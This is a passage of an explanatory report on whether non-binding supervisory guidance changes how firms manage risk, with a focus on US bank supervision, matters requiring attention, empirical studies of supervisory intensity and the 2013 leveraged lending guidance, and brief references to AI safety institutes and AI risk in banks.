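# Does Non-Binding Supervisory Guidance Change How Firms Manage AI Risk?

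## What is non-binding supervisory guidance, and how could it change a firm?

Non-binding supervisory guidance is a published statement of what an official body that oversees firms considers good practice, without the force of law. Bank supervisors have issued such statements for decades, on subjects from lending standards to computer security. Governments now use similar means to influence how firms handle artificial intelligence (AI). Financial supervisors publish expectations about the AI that banks and insurers use. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have made public promises to governments, and breaking these promises carries no legal penalty in itself.

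It is hard to establish whether any of this changes what firms do, because most of the bodies that issue guidance to banks can also fine a bank, restrict its business or refuse its merger. A bank may follow their guidance because it finds the advice sound or because it fears those powers. Backing power is a supervisor's power to penalise or restrict a firm, held but not used in the case at hand. It distinguishes a bank supervisor's advice from that of a body that can only advise.

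### Supervision and its instruments

Regulation means writing rules that apply to every firm of a given kind, while supervision means continually overseeing individual firms by reviewing their reports, inspecting their systems and talking with their managers. In banking, one agency often does both. Three federal agencies share most of this work in the United States: the Federal Reserve, which is the central bank; the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks; and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and oversees many state-chartered banks.

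A statute binds because a legislature passed it. A rule, or regulation, binds because a statute gave an agency authority to write it, and a US agency must normally publish a draft and consider public comments first. Guidance is non-binding and exempt from that procedure. Agencies use it to announce how they intend to exercise their discretion, under labels such as advisory, circular, bulletin or answers to frequent questions. Nobody has a full count of this guidance, but *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*, published in 2019 by the legal scholar Nicholas Parrillo, cites estimates that an agency's guidance fills twenty, forty or even two hundred times as many pages as its regulations.

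British financial supervisors also send "Dear CEO" letters to the heads of a whole group of firms at once. The OCC addresses its bulletins similarly, and sent *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) to the chief executives of all national banks. A survey or self-assessment questionnaire may contain no standard, but a manager who answers twenty questions about AI can guess what the supervisor will look for next. In a thematic review, which US agencies call a horizontal review, a supervisor compares how several firms handle one subject and reports its findings to the firms or the public. The least formal instrument is a private conversation. Economists call an official request or pressure to act in a certain way, with no legal order behind it, moral suasion. Any of these channels can carry a supervisory expectation, which is a practice that a supervisor says it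 expects of firms, whether or not it can penalise a firm for lacking it.

AI safety institutes are government bodies that study and test advanced AI models, usually by agreement with the developers. Britain set up the first in November 2023, and the United States followed within months. They have since been renamed the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, respectively. An institute can publish a testing method or tell a developer privately that a model gave dangerous answers, much as a bank supervisor can issue guidance or private feedback. Unlike the supervisor, though, it has little power to order changes.

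### From an examiner's remark to a penalty

A US bank deals with its supervisor mainly through examinations, which are usually confidential inspections of the bank's books, systems and controls. If an examiner finds a weakness, the mildest response is a supervisory observation, an informal remark. A stronger response is a matter requiring attention (MRA), a confidential written criticism that goes to the bank's management and board and that the bank must act on. A more urgent version is called a matter requiring immediate attention, and MRA refers to both here. An enforcement action is more severe than either, and is a formal legal step such as an order or a fine.

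Examinations also contribute to a confidential rating. The best-known scale, CAMELS, covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Banks in satisfactory condition generally receive a rating every 12 to 18 months, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*, and a serious enough deficiency can lower the rating. The rating matters to the bank because the Federal Reserve can weigh supervisory criticisms when a bank applies to expand.

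MRAs are common at large banks. At the end of 2025 the eight largest US banking groups had 121 outstanding, about 15 each. The 3,316 community banking organisations, those with less than $10 billion in assets, had 1,007, or roughly one for every three firms. The largest category of MRAs at these smaller banks was information technology and operational risk, which would probably include many failures of AI systems.

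The thresholds for these steps changed in 2026. On August 27 the OCC and FDIC issued a joint rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), which took effect on November 2, as Orrick reported in *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The Federal Reserve did not join the rulemaking but adopted comparable standards through its own guidance, as the law firm Crowell noted in *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026). Two senior Federal Reserve officials, Guynn and Williams, gave staff the thresholds in April in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), and the Federal Reserve issued another version of the statement on September 24. The table compares the thresholds in the joint rule and the April statement for findings about a bank's safety and soundness.

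| Response | What the bank must do | OCC and FDIC threshold | Federal Reserve threshold (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | Nothing | A weakness below the MRA standard | A shortcoming below the MRA standard |
| MRA | Correct the deficiency | An imprudent practice that could reasonably be expected to do material financial harm | A deficiency with a significant probability of significant financial harm |
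| Enforcement action | Obey an order, pay a fine or, at the extreme, lose deposit insurance | An imprudent practice that is likely to do material financial harm | Conduct with an abnormal probability of abnormal financial harm |

Financial harm that has already happened can also meet the tests for an MRA or an enforcement action. The OCC and FDIC also count a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund, and they may issue an MRA for an actual breach of banking law.

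Fewer weaknesses now require a bank to act. The OCC expects to issue fewer MRAs and estimates that this will likely save banks more than $100 million a year. The Federal Reserve began reviewing its outstanding MRAs in February 2026 and has closed some and downgraded others to observations. Opponents of the joint rule argued that poor policies and procedures are early signs of financial trouble. The OCC and FDIC replied that this did not match their supervisory experience.

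The dispute matters for AI because a bank with no inventory of its AI systems has a gap in its procedures but perhaps no loss. An examiner could probably issue only an observation, unless they could see how the gap might lead to material financial harm. The agencies' example of a technology problem that could lead to such harm is unsupported operating systems and poor patching, which attackers commonly exploit and other controls may not readily offset. The change also affects how to read the research on banking. Any study with data from before October 2025, when the Federal Reserve issued the first version of its principles, describes banks at a time when examiners used MRAs more broadly than they do now.

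### Punishing the danger, not the breach of guidance

In the *Interagency Statement Clarifying the Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2018), the federal regulators of banks, credit unions and consumer finance (the Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC, NCUA and CFPB) state that supervisory guidance lacks the force of law. They do not take enforcement action based on it, and their examiners will not criticise a firm for a "violation" of it.

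Two trade groups, the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, petitioned for a formal rule because they wanted something that later officials could not simply drop. The Federal Reserve granted much of what they asked, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Fed Issues Final Rules Clarifying Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021). The Federal Reserve's *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021) bound the Board of Governors to an amended version of the 2018 statement and made clear that the ban on criticism extends to MRAs. The other four agencies, including the OCC in its own *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021), adopted similar rules. The petitioners had also asked the agencies to reserve MRAs for breaches of law and demonstrably unsafe practices. The agencies refused at the time, saying that examiners should catch bad practice before it gets that far. The 2026 thresholds meet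 much of that request.

The non-binding status of guidance does not protect a bank whose conduct is itself dangerous. Suppose guidance recommends an independent test of every credit model before use, and a bank skips the test. An examiner cannot write that the bank failed to comply with the guidance, but can write that lending on an untested model is imprudent and could reasonably be expected to cause material losses. The examiner can also cite the guidance as an example of sound conduct. If material harm is likely, the agency can treat the lending as an "unsafe or unsound practice", the statutory ground for orders and fines.

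The phrase "unsafe or unsound practice" has been loosely defined for sixty years. In 1966 John Horne, then chairman of the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, described it to Congress as conduct "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation" that might lead to abnormal risk or loss, and courts later adopted his description. The 2026 rule is the first to define the term by regulation, as the law firm Cooley pointed out in *FDIC, OCC Redefine 'Unsafe or Unsound Practices' and Raise Bar for MRAs*. But the OCC and FDIC declined to list the accepted standards and left them to examiners' judgement, saying only that prudence does not require best practice. A bank that wants to know what an examiner will regard as prudent therefore still has good reason to read the guidance.

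One commenter on the 2021 rule wrote that the line between criticism "on the basis of" guidance and criticism that makes "reference" to it would be hard for "human beings to parse in practice", and predicted that examiners would hold back. A commenter on the industry's side feared instead that references to guidance would become the real basis for criticism. The Federal Reserve held that the line was clear. It also refused to treat the examples in guidance as a safe harbour, so a bank that follows them can still face criticism. Lawyers writing on JD Supra in 2018 warned banks not to count on being able to ignore guidance without consequences.

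Similarly, under the 2026 rule, OCC and FDIC examiners may not ask a bank to respond to a supervisory observation, or turn it into an MRA merely because the bank ignored it through several examinations. They may still use the facts behind the observation to support a rating.

### Five routes to a change in behaviour

Guidance could change a firm by giving it information or by setting a common standard for it and its competitors. A firm might also follow guidance because it fears the powers a supervisor could use to back it, because it is concerned about its reputation and legal liability, or because it and the supervisor exchange favours over time. Several of these can apply at once.

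Guidance can change a firm simply by informing it, even if the supervisor has no power to compel the firm. A supervisor sees many firms and may know of a failure or a remedy that any single firm has missed. Guidance can also clarify what is allowed. *Uncovering the Hidden World of Administrative Guidance* (Rubin, 2022), a review of Parrillo's study, identifies clarity as what regulated firms want most. One of Parrillo's informants asked only to hear what was allowed, and promised, "I'll devise a business model within that." But while a firm will usually act when it learns of a risk to itself, it may not act when the risk is to other people.

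By setting a common standard, guidance can help firms become more careful together when each would like to but fears losing business to less careful rivals. Parrillo found that firms watch for departures from guidance, and that when an agency lets one firm off, its competitors protest and some may stop cooperating. But if guidance reaches only some competitors, the discouraged activity can move to the others, a problem known as risk migration.

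Guidance could change a firm through fear of the power behind it, which is the explanation lawyers and economists usually think of first. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite gave this explanation its best-known form in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which describes enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the base with persuasion, moves up to warnings and fines if the firm does not cooperate, and at the top can take away the firm's licence. It moves back down when the firm cooperates. In their account, most cases end at the base because both sides know the regulator can escalate. The theory implies that advice from a body that cannot escalate should carry less weight, even if the wording is identical.

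Parrillo's evidence fits this picture in part. He interviewed 135 people from agencies, industry and non-governmental organisations, across eight fields of regulation, and found that firms often face overwhelming pressure to follow guidance that is formally optional. He traced the pressure to four conditions:

- The firm needs the agency's approval for something it wants, such as a permit.
- The agency monitors the firm continuously, so the firm invests in a good relationship as insurance against the breaches it will sooner or later commit.
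- The firm employs compliance officers, whose training and careers incline them to keep the agency content.
- The firm expects that an enforcement case would be costly.

Banks meet all four. Pressure was weak elsewhere, such as in workplace safety outside large firms and in the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection work. Parrillo also concluded that the pressure comes mostly from the structure Congress created, and seldom from officials who set out to coerce. Interviews can show that people feel pressure and how they explain it, but not how much conduct changed. Parrillo also found his interviewees largely through the Administrative Conference of the United States, which commissioned the study.

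Reputation and legal liability let outsiders put pressure on a firm. Once a supervisor has published a standard, journalists, investors and customers can hold a firm to it, and a court may treat it as evidence of what a careful firm would have done. In US banking, outsiders rely mainly on published guidance and on formal orders, which are generally public, because examination findings and ratings are confidential. An AI developer's voluntary commitment depends far more on reputation, since it is public from the start.

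The least visible route is an exchange of favours. Albert Breton and Ronald Wintrobe proposed it in *A Theory of "Moral" Suasion* (1978), a paper about central banks and the commercial banks they deal with. They asked why a profit-seeking bank would grant a request that costs it money when no law obliges it to, and answered that the bank expects the authority to return the favour later. On this view, moral suasion works where the two sides deal with each other repeatedly and the authority has discretion over things the bank wants. Guynn and Williams gave a small modern example in their memo to Federal Reserve staff. A bank that finds its own serious deficiency and promptly starts a reasonable repair will normally receive an observation instead of an MRA. However, the public is worse off if the supervisor returns favours by being lenient.

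### When does it pay to comply?

A simple rule brings these routes together. A firm complies when

C < B + p × L

where C is the cost of doing what the guidance recommends, B is the direct benefit to the firm, p is the probability that the supervisor escalates if the firm does nothing, and L is the cost of that escalation to the firm. Information, a common standard, reputation and favours all work through B. Backing power works through p and L.

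In this example, which uses invented numbers, a supervisor recommends that a bank keep an inventory of its AI systems and have each one independently tested. The work would cost $2 million a year and avoid an expected $1.2 million in losses from faulty systems. The bank would decline on those figures alone, but it also sees a 10 percent chance that an examiner will notice the omission and issue an MRA. Responding would cost $5 million in staff time and consultants. There would then be a 20 percent chance of a formal order costing $50 million, which adds $10 million to the expected cost. L is therefore $15 million, and p × L is $1.5 million. Adding the $1.2 million in avoided losses brings the right-hand side to $2.7 million, which is more than the $2 million cost of the work, so the bank complies.

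Small changes reverse the decision. The bank declines if the chance of escalation falls below about 5.3 percent. It also declines if formal orders are no longer a possibility, because L drops to $5 million and the right-hand side to $1.7 million. A developer that gets the same advice from an institute with no power to back it up has p = 0, so it will act only if the direct benefit exceeds the full $2 million.

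The bank could instead write a policy on AI testing for $300,000 and leave its practice unchanged. If examiners mostly read documents, the policy might cut the chance of escalation to 2 percent, which would make the expected cost of escalation $300,000 and the total $600,000. That is less than the net $800,000 for full compliance or the $1.5 million for doing nothing. If examiners look more closely and the chance falls only to 4 percent, the total would be $900,000 and full compliance would cost less.

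The rule has three limitations. It treats the firm as a single decision-maker, but a compliance officer may press for a measure that costs the firm more than it gains. It depends on what managers believe about p, and they can be wrong for years. B also includes only the firm's own benefit, so harm that an AI system does to other people counts only when they can sue, complain or take their business elsewhere.

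### What would count as evidence

Guidance can change a firm on paper, in practice, or in outcomes. Change on paper means new policies and disclosures. Change in practice means that staff act differently, for example by testing a system or postponing its launch. Change in outcomes means less actual risk or harm. Researchers can easily count policies, but conduct is harder to observe, and the harms at issue may be too rare to measure over a few years. As the example shows, a firm can have good reasons to change only its policies and disclosures, so a rise in the number of AI policies is weak evidence that risk has fallen.

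Evidence at any level needs a comparison group. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 banks adopt an AI policy in the year after guidance appears. If 50 of 100 similar firms not covered by the guidance do the same, it accounts for about ten of the 60. It is harder to rule out that the firms would have acted anyway. Supervisors often base guidance on what the better firms already do, and the scandal or new technology that prompts the guidance also alarms the firms. Researchers therefore look for differences that have little to do with a firm's own intentions, such as a size threshold that places one bank under closer supervision than a nearly identical one. Even a good comparison can mislead if risk moves elsewhere. US guidance on leveraged lending, meaning loans to companies already deep in debt, covered banks but not other lenders, so if business moved from banks to those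 lenders, the gap between the two groups would overstate the fall in total risk.

Data are scarce as well. The FDIC wrote in 2026 that negative feedback from examiners may discourage banks from some activities, but that it lacked the data to quantify the benefit of reducing this effect. Under the joint rule, examiners at the OCC and FDIC may not track whether a bank acts on a supervisory observation, beyond ordinary examination records, so the two agencies will collect little evidence on whether these non-binding observations work. The Federal Reserve's review offers a better chance to find out. Where its staff downgraded an MRA to an observation, the bank and the weakness stayed the same, but the bank no longer had a duty to fix it. A researcher with access to the confidential files could check how many of those banks finished fixing the weakness.

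## Do banks take less risk when supervisors watch them more closely?

Most research suggests that banks take less risk under closer supervision, but cause and effect are hard to separate because supervisors spend the most time on the banks that worry them. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) reports that the Federal Reserve spends two to three times as many hours on companies with poor ratings as on those with good ones. A simple comparison therefore makes supervision look harmful, because the banks that get the most attention also have more bad loans.

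Supervisory intensity is the amount of attention a firm gets from its supervisor. Economists study its effects by comparing banks that got more or less attention for reasons unrelated to their financial health.

### Large banks in small districts

The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, through twelve regional Reserve Banks. Their district boundaries date from 1913, and the country's banking centres have shifted since then. At the end of 2014, the largest company in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A company with $20 billion would rank near the top in St Louis but much lower in New York.

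Each Reserve Bank deploys its own examiners, and Hirtle and colleagues expected the largest firms in each district to get extra attention. This is because senior supervisors can follow only a handful of firms closely and may worry most about failures that would hurt the regional economy. In time records from 2006 to 2014, firms in roughly the top five of their district received more than twice as many supervisory hours as their size, complexity, performance and rating would predict. An earlier version of the study put the difference at 15 to 50 percent, according to *How Does Supervision Affect Banks?* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the method.

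The researchers then matched each top-ranked firm with two lower-ranked firms in other districts that had a similar size, complexity, mix of business and local market share. The comparison covers 1991 to 2014. It leaves out the largest firms because no lower-ranked firm in another district is large enough to match them. The largest top-ranked firm they could match had just under $100 billion in assets.

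The share of loans that were non-performing, meaning that borrowers had stopped repaying them on time, was 0.48 percentage points, or about a quarter, lower at the top-ranked firms. Return on assets, which is profit as a share of assets, was about the same in both groups but 40 percent less volatile at the top-ranked firms. Growth did not differ significantly either. The researchers estimate that 20 percent more supervisory hours reduces the volatility of earnings by 9 to 10 percent, which protects a bank against default about as well as extra capital worth 1.5 to 2 percent of its assets. The volatility result is firmer than the bad-loan result, which was no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed for differences between districts.

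Top-ranked firms were no more likely to have a chief risk officer or a risk committee, and they did not receive significantly more MRAs. Someone who looked only at these measures would have concluded that the extra attention had no effect.

Consumer lending was an exception, as the top-ranked firms had no fewer bad loans. Hirtle and colleagues suggest that supervisors have less to contribute there because lending decisions depend largely on credit scores, but they concede that they may not have properly accounted for credit cards and car loans. If the first explanation is right, general supervisory attention may reduce risk less where a statistical model makes the decisions, which is where many of the risks from AI in banking would arise.

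Most of the benefit appears during downturns. *How Does Supervision Affect Bank Performance during Downturns?* (2020), a Liberty Street Economics post by the same researchers and a colleague, showed that the two groups looked fairly similar in normal years but diverged around the recessions of the early 1990s, 2001 and 2007 to 2009. It recommends judging supervisory programmes over a full economic cycle. By the same logic, a study of new guidance that covers only a few quiet years could easily miss the guidance's effect.

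The main weakness is that rank is not random. The leading bank in a small district may have loyal depositors or a comfortable local market, and so more to lose from taking risks. Hirtle and colleagues got similar results when they also matched firms on recent profits and stock market value, but they could not rule this explanation out. They also could not track how firms changed after entering or leaving the top group, because too few did.

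### When the examiners left

A cleaner, accidental experiment began in September 1983, when the Federal Home Loan Bank of Little Rock moved to Dallas, officially for better transport links. The bank supervised thrifts (savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans) in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned instead of moving, leaving only two people in the field to supervise almost 500 thrifts. The rules stayed the same, so *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) could compare federally chartered thrifts in the district with those elsewhere in the country, which faced identical rules but still had their supervisors.

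By the end of 1985, the thrifts in the district had raised the share of their assets in risky property investments by about 7 percentage points more than thrifts elsewhere. They also grew 15 to 21 percent faster. Their reported capital ratios improved slightly, which would have made them look safer, but only because they made more use of accounting items such as goodwill. Without these items, their capital fell by about 1 percent of assets compared with other thrifts, a large drop for an industry whose official net worth averaged about 3.5 percent of assets.

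Kandrac and Schlusche attribute about 24 additional thrift failures, costing the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion, to the lapse in supervision. Insolvent thrifts also stayed open longer, which made each failure more expensive.

The oil boom and bust in Texas and Louisiana is unlikely to fully explain the increase in risk, because risk also rose in Arkansas, which had little oil, relative to neighbouring Missouri, which was in another district. Similar commercial banks in the same five states had different supervisors and did not change their behaviour.

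The extra risk-taking stopped in 1986, when other districts lent 250 staff for a six-week blitz. However, the blitz also brought 76 percent more enforcement actions than the whole of the previous year, and staff referred more than 500 cases to the Department of Justice, so the thrifts faced much more punishment as well as more attention. The setting was also extreme. Congress had only recently let thrifts into unfamiliar kinds of lending, many had almost no capital left to lose, and supervision had nearly vanished. The episode is strong evidence that supervision matters, but weaker evidence of what an extra week of supervision would do at a bank that already gets plenty.

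Research on less drastic changes has produced similar results. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela collected the locations of more than 60 OCC field offices between 1984 and 2014. A nearby office might know a bank better, they explained in *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), but it might also become too friendly with the bank. Hirtle and colleagues, reviewing this and similar work, report that banks took more risk and earned less after a nearby office closed.

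### More frequent examinations

US law requires examiners to visit every bank at least once every 12 months, but allows 18 months for small banks in good condition. Between 1994 and 2006 the size cutoff for most of these banks was $250 million in assets, then it rose to $500 million. A bank just above the cutoff is much like one just below it, except that examiners visit it more often. *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Rezende and Wu, 2013) uses this difference in exam frequency to study healthy banks from 1994 to 2012. Because the cutoff moved, Rezende and Wu could also check whether something else changed at $250 million or $500 million.

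Banks just above the cutoff went about 98 fewer days between examinations. Rezende and Wu estimate that shortening the interval by 100 days lowered non-performing loans by 0.64 percentage points, compared with an average of about 1 percent of loans. It also raised return on equity, the profit shareholders earn on their investment, by 1.68 points from an average of about 12 percent. Interest margins did not change, so the extra profit seems to have come from smaller losses.

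These effects are surprisingly large, and their direction is more credible than their size. Moving from an examination every 500 days to one every 400 adds only about two examinations a decade, which seems too few to remove nearly two-thirds of a bank's bad loans. The main estimates also rely on fitting a curve to separate the effect of examinations from that of bank size. Such estimates can be fragile, although the results held up with a more flexible curve.

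The study also covers only small banks that were already healthy. Emmons, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis, said in *Discussion of "The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance"* (2012) that the title of an earlier draft should have mentioned small banks, since the draft had no general lessons for large US banks or for other countries.

### Tougher examiners find more bad loans

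Banks with a state charter have two supervisors, their state's banking department and either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. Since the mid-1990s, the two have taken turns examining many of the healthy ones. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses examinations from 1996 to 2010 to compare how state and federal examiners treated the same bank under the same rules. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. Banks reported more capital under federal examiners, but also lower profits and more bad loans. Some of these figures began to shift before the federal examiners arrived, and the researchers suspect that banks were trying to look healthier for the examination.

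Timing probably explains the apparent contradiction with the finding that closer supervision reduces bad loans. A tough examiner first makes a bank admit to the bad loans it already has. Any improvement in new lending takes years to show up, whereas federal and state examiners usually swapped places after 12 or 18 months. A rise in reported problems soon after an examination can therefore be a good sign. Similarly, a bank that starts looking for faulty AI systems will probably report more of them at first.

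Agarwal and colleagues also found that banks failed more often in states whose examiners were lenient compared with their federal counterparts. This is weaker evidence than the comparison within each bank, because state examiners were most lenient where unemployment was high, and a weak local economy can cause banks to fail regardless of who examines them. The study also measures how strict examiners were, not how much time they spent examining banks.

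*The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2019) examined surprise inspections of Italian banks, which the central bank selected almost at random. Inspected banks then reclassified more of their loans as non-performing. The researchers concluded that banks tend to hide losses unless someone checks, often by "evergreening", which means lending more to a struggling firm so that it can keep up its payments. Lending fell for a while after the inspections, but the researchers also found benefits for the wider economy. The near-random selection makes this one of the more convincing studies. However, the inspectors could even read a bank's correspondence with a borrower, which made these inspections much more intrusive than ordinary supervisory contact.

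Bonfim and colleagues (2023), in *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending*, found that inspected banks in Portugal became less willing to keep failing firms going. They studied two special rounds of inspections, both largely a surprise to the banks. The first, in mid-2012, covered loans to construction and property firms, and the second, a year later, covered all sectors. Because firms often borrow from several banks at once, the researchers could compare how an inspected bank and an uninspected one treated the same failing firm in the same quarter. A decline in the firm itself therefore can't explain the difference.

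However, the Portuguese inspectors examined loans one by one and could speak to the borrowers. A bank may have stopped lending to a failing firm because an inspector pointed to that loan, without becoming more careful about the rest of its business. The effect might therefore be limited to the loans the inspectors checked.

### Costs and conflicts of interest

Some of the evidence is unfavourable. Hirtle and colleagues note that most earlier US studies found that banks lend more slowly or more selectively when supervisors apply tougher standards. Research across countries by Ross Levine and others found that giving supervisors more power was associated with weaker banking systems and more corruption in lending in most countries. The only exceptions were countries with the best political institutions. Rezende and Wu reply that such comparisons can mislead, because trouble in the banking industry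 also leads governments to strengthen supervision.

Stricter supervision does not always reduce lending. *The Death of a Regulator* (Granja and Leuz, 2024) studies banks that moved to stricter supervisors when their federal regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, was abolished. These banks then increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10 percent. One possible reason is that the new supervisors made them assess and manage loans better.

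Supervisors can also go easy on the firms they oversee, a problem called capture. In a 2012 draft, Agarwal and colleagues listed capture by the industry as one possible reason state examiners were lenient. By the 2013 version, they had found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient in the hope of getting jobs at the banks. They put more weight on the states' concern for their local economies and on shortages of money and trained staff.

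The research has a potential conflict of interest. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser worked for the New York Fed when they did their study, and Kandrac, Schlusche, Rezende and Wu worked for the Federal Reserve Board. Few outsiders could repeat the work because they rarely see confidential examination records.

### Attention or the threat behind it?

Every supervisor in these studies had the power to take enforcement action, even when it was only asking questions. The studies therefore do not show how much of the effect of closer supervision came from useful information and how much from fear of escalation.

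Fear of punishment may not be the only reason that closely supervised banks take less risk. If banks gave up profitable risks only to avoid punishment, closer supervision should have made them less profitable, but Hirtle and colleagues found no significant fall in profits, and Rezende and Wu found a rise. Bisetti (2019) argues in *The Value of Regulators as Monitors* that supervision makes banks more valuable because shareholders can spend less on monitoring managers themselves. These findings do not show that advice alone would have worked, because managers may have needed the threat of punishment before they would do what was good for their shareholders.

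The European Central Bank (ECB) was worried about loans on offices and shops after the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022 it sent inspectors to 22 large banks for up to three months each. It used a weaker form of supervision on another 15, a desk-based thematic review of how they handled these loans. *Effectiveness of supervisory activities in mitigating banks' commercial real estate risk* (Jo, Demartis and Palligkinis, 2026) compared both groups with 44 banks that had neither an inspection nor a review. It tracked the coverage ratio, which is the money a bank sets aside for losses as a share of its bad loans.

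Inspected banks raised their coverage ratio by 12 to 15 percentage points compared with the banks left alone, and the effect lasted at least two years. After the desk-based review, the ratio rose immediately, but the gain disappeared after two quarters. The review's average effect over the whole period was at most 4 percentage points and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The inspections differed from the review in several ways at once, so we can't conclude from this comparison that attention without compulsion wears off quickly. The inspections usually ended in binding demands, but they were also longer, more detailed and more focused on loan losses. Inspectors imposed or recommended about 13 measures per bank, compared with five after the review. The ECB also chose the banks according to risk, so Jo and colleagues describe their results as associations, not proof of cause and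 effect. Part of the rise in coverage may be banks setting aside the money that inspectors told them to.

The closest attempt to isolate the effect of supervisors' attention is *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision* (Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, 2025), a study of Brazil. Since the end of 2010, Brazil's central bank has used software that scans banks' reports for early signs of trouble, such as a sudden fall in capital that still leaves a bank above the legal minimum. When the software raises an alert, a supervisor contacts the bank, sometimes only by email. The contact is confidential, carries no penalty and does not require the bank to raise capital. The paper compares it to a "matter requiring attention" (MRA) in the United States. Of the 1,285 lenders studied, 204 had at least one such contact between 2010 and 2022, and half of the issues took 25 days or less to resolve.

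After a contact, lenders reported about 20 percent more problem loans and set aside about 20 percent more for losses. They also cut credit to borrowers who were behind on their payments by 5 percent compared with other borrowers, and charged them higher interest. Total lending did not fall. The weaker borrowers could not fully replace the lost credit, and their revenues and employment dropped by about 1 percent. That drop is small compared with the damage to the wider economy that other researchers have found after formal enforcement actions. Few of the contacts concerned lending, so the lenders were probably not just correcting loans that a supervisor had pointed out.

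Degryse and colleagues attribute the change to moral suasion. In their view, lenders learned from the contacts what the supervisor thought and how much it could see. Contacts by more experienced supervisors had larger effects, which fits that explanation.

But fear of penalties could explain some of their other results just as well. The effect came mainly from contacts about possible breaches of regulation, where a penalty would be easiest to imagine, rather than inconsistent figures. Other lenders in the same town also began to report more bad loans, although the supervisor had not contacted them. The researchers call this a deterrence effect and link it to a stronger expectation of future enforcement. The supervisor threatened nobody, but it was the central bank and could still send inspectors. To separate the effect of attention from that of threat, researchers would need to study a body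 that watches banks just as closely but cannot act on what it sees, and none of these studies did.

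## What happened when US supervisors told banks to cut back on risky loans?

In March 2013, US bank supervisors published guidance to restrain leveraged loans, which are loans to companies already deep in debt, but it had little effect for about twenty months. Large banks cut back sharply after supervisors published clarifications in November 2014, a year in which supervisors also pressed individual banks. Supervisors had the same legal powers throughout, so the episode is the closest thing to a test of whether banks respond to guidance itself or to the expectation that a supervisor will act on it.

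### What the guidance asked for

Private equity firms use leveraged loans to buy companies, and companies use them to fund acquisitions or payouts to shareholders. A bank usually arranges the loan and then sells much of it to a group of lenders called a syndicate, which may include investment funds. The bank earns fees for arranging the loan even if it keeps only a small part, so it can profit from a loan that later goes bad.

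The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC issued the *Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2013) to replace a 2001 version. The agencies had seen lending grow quickly, more unregulated investors take part, and loan contracts give lenders less protection. Many banks had also been left holding large commitments to risky borrowers when investors lost interest in buying the loans.

The guidance compares a company's debt with its EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation), a rough measure of the cash it generates. Under common definitions, a loan is leveraged if the borrower's total debt exceeds four times EBITDA or its senior debt, which has first claim on repayment, exceeds three times. The agencies wrote that total debt above six times EBITDA "raises concerns for most industries". They also considered how fast a borrower could repay, and commonly accepted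 a loan as sound on this point if the borrower could repay all its senior secured debt, or at least half its total debt, within five to seven years.

A loan above the marker would often fail the repayment test too. For example, a hypothetical company with EBITDA of $100 million and debt of $650 million would owe 6.5 times EBITDA. At 8 percent, it would initially pay $52 million a year in interest, leaving $48 million. Repaying half the debt over seven years would take about $46 million a year, leaving almost nothing for tax and new equipment.

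None of these figures was a legal limit. During the consultation, banks complained that the agencies were drawing "bright lines". The agencies replied that each bank should set its own definition of a leveraged loan. They also said the guidance was "not a rulemaking action", but warned that a bank with a large leveraged lending business and weak controls might be found to be engaging in unsafe and unsound practices.

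The agencies expected the guidance to affect 75 institutions. They estimated that the paperwork would take each one an average of about 1,150 hours to set up and 1,040 hours a year to maintain, the latter being roughly half of one employee's working time. That is a trivial cost for a large bank. The agencies did not estimate the larger cost of turning down profitable loans.

### Banks cut back only after the clarifications

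*Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk* (Kim, Plosser and Santos, 2018) found that the guidance reduced banks' leveraged lending, but only after supervisors issued the clarifications. Lending fell mainly at large, closely supervised banks. This fits the research on supervisory hours, although large banks also had the most to cut because they arrange many of these loans.

In an earlier Liberty Street Economics blog post, *Did the Supervisory Guidance on Leveraged Lending Work?* (2016), the same researchers tracked new leveraged lending from the start of 2011 by type of lender. They used a commercial database of syndicated loans and counted a loan as leveraged if its interest rate was at least 2.5 percentage points above LIBOR, then the standard benchmark rate. They included only term loans, which the borrower takes as a fixed sum, and not credit lines. Leveraged lending fell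 most at the banks that a special Federal Reserve committee oversaw because their troubles could threaten the country's financial stability. Nonbank lenders, such as private equity firms, increased their leveraged lending.

The post dated the fall from early 2013, when total leveraged lending peaked, but the 2018 paper placed the effect after the clarifications. The later date is more convincing because the 2018 paper is the fuller study and a second group of researchers found the same timing in different data.

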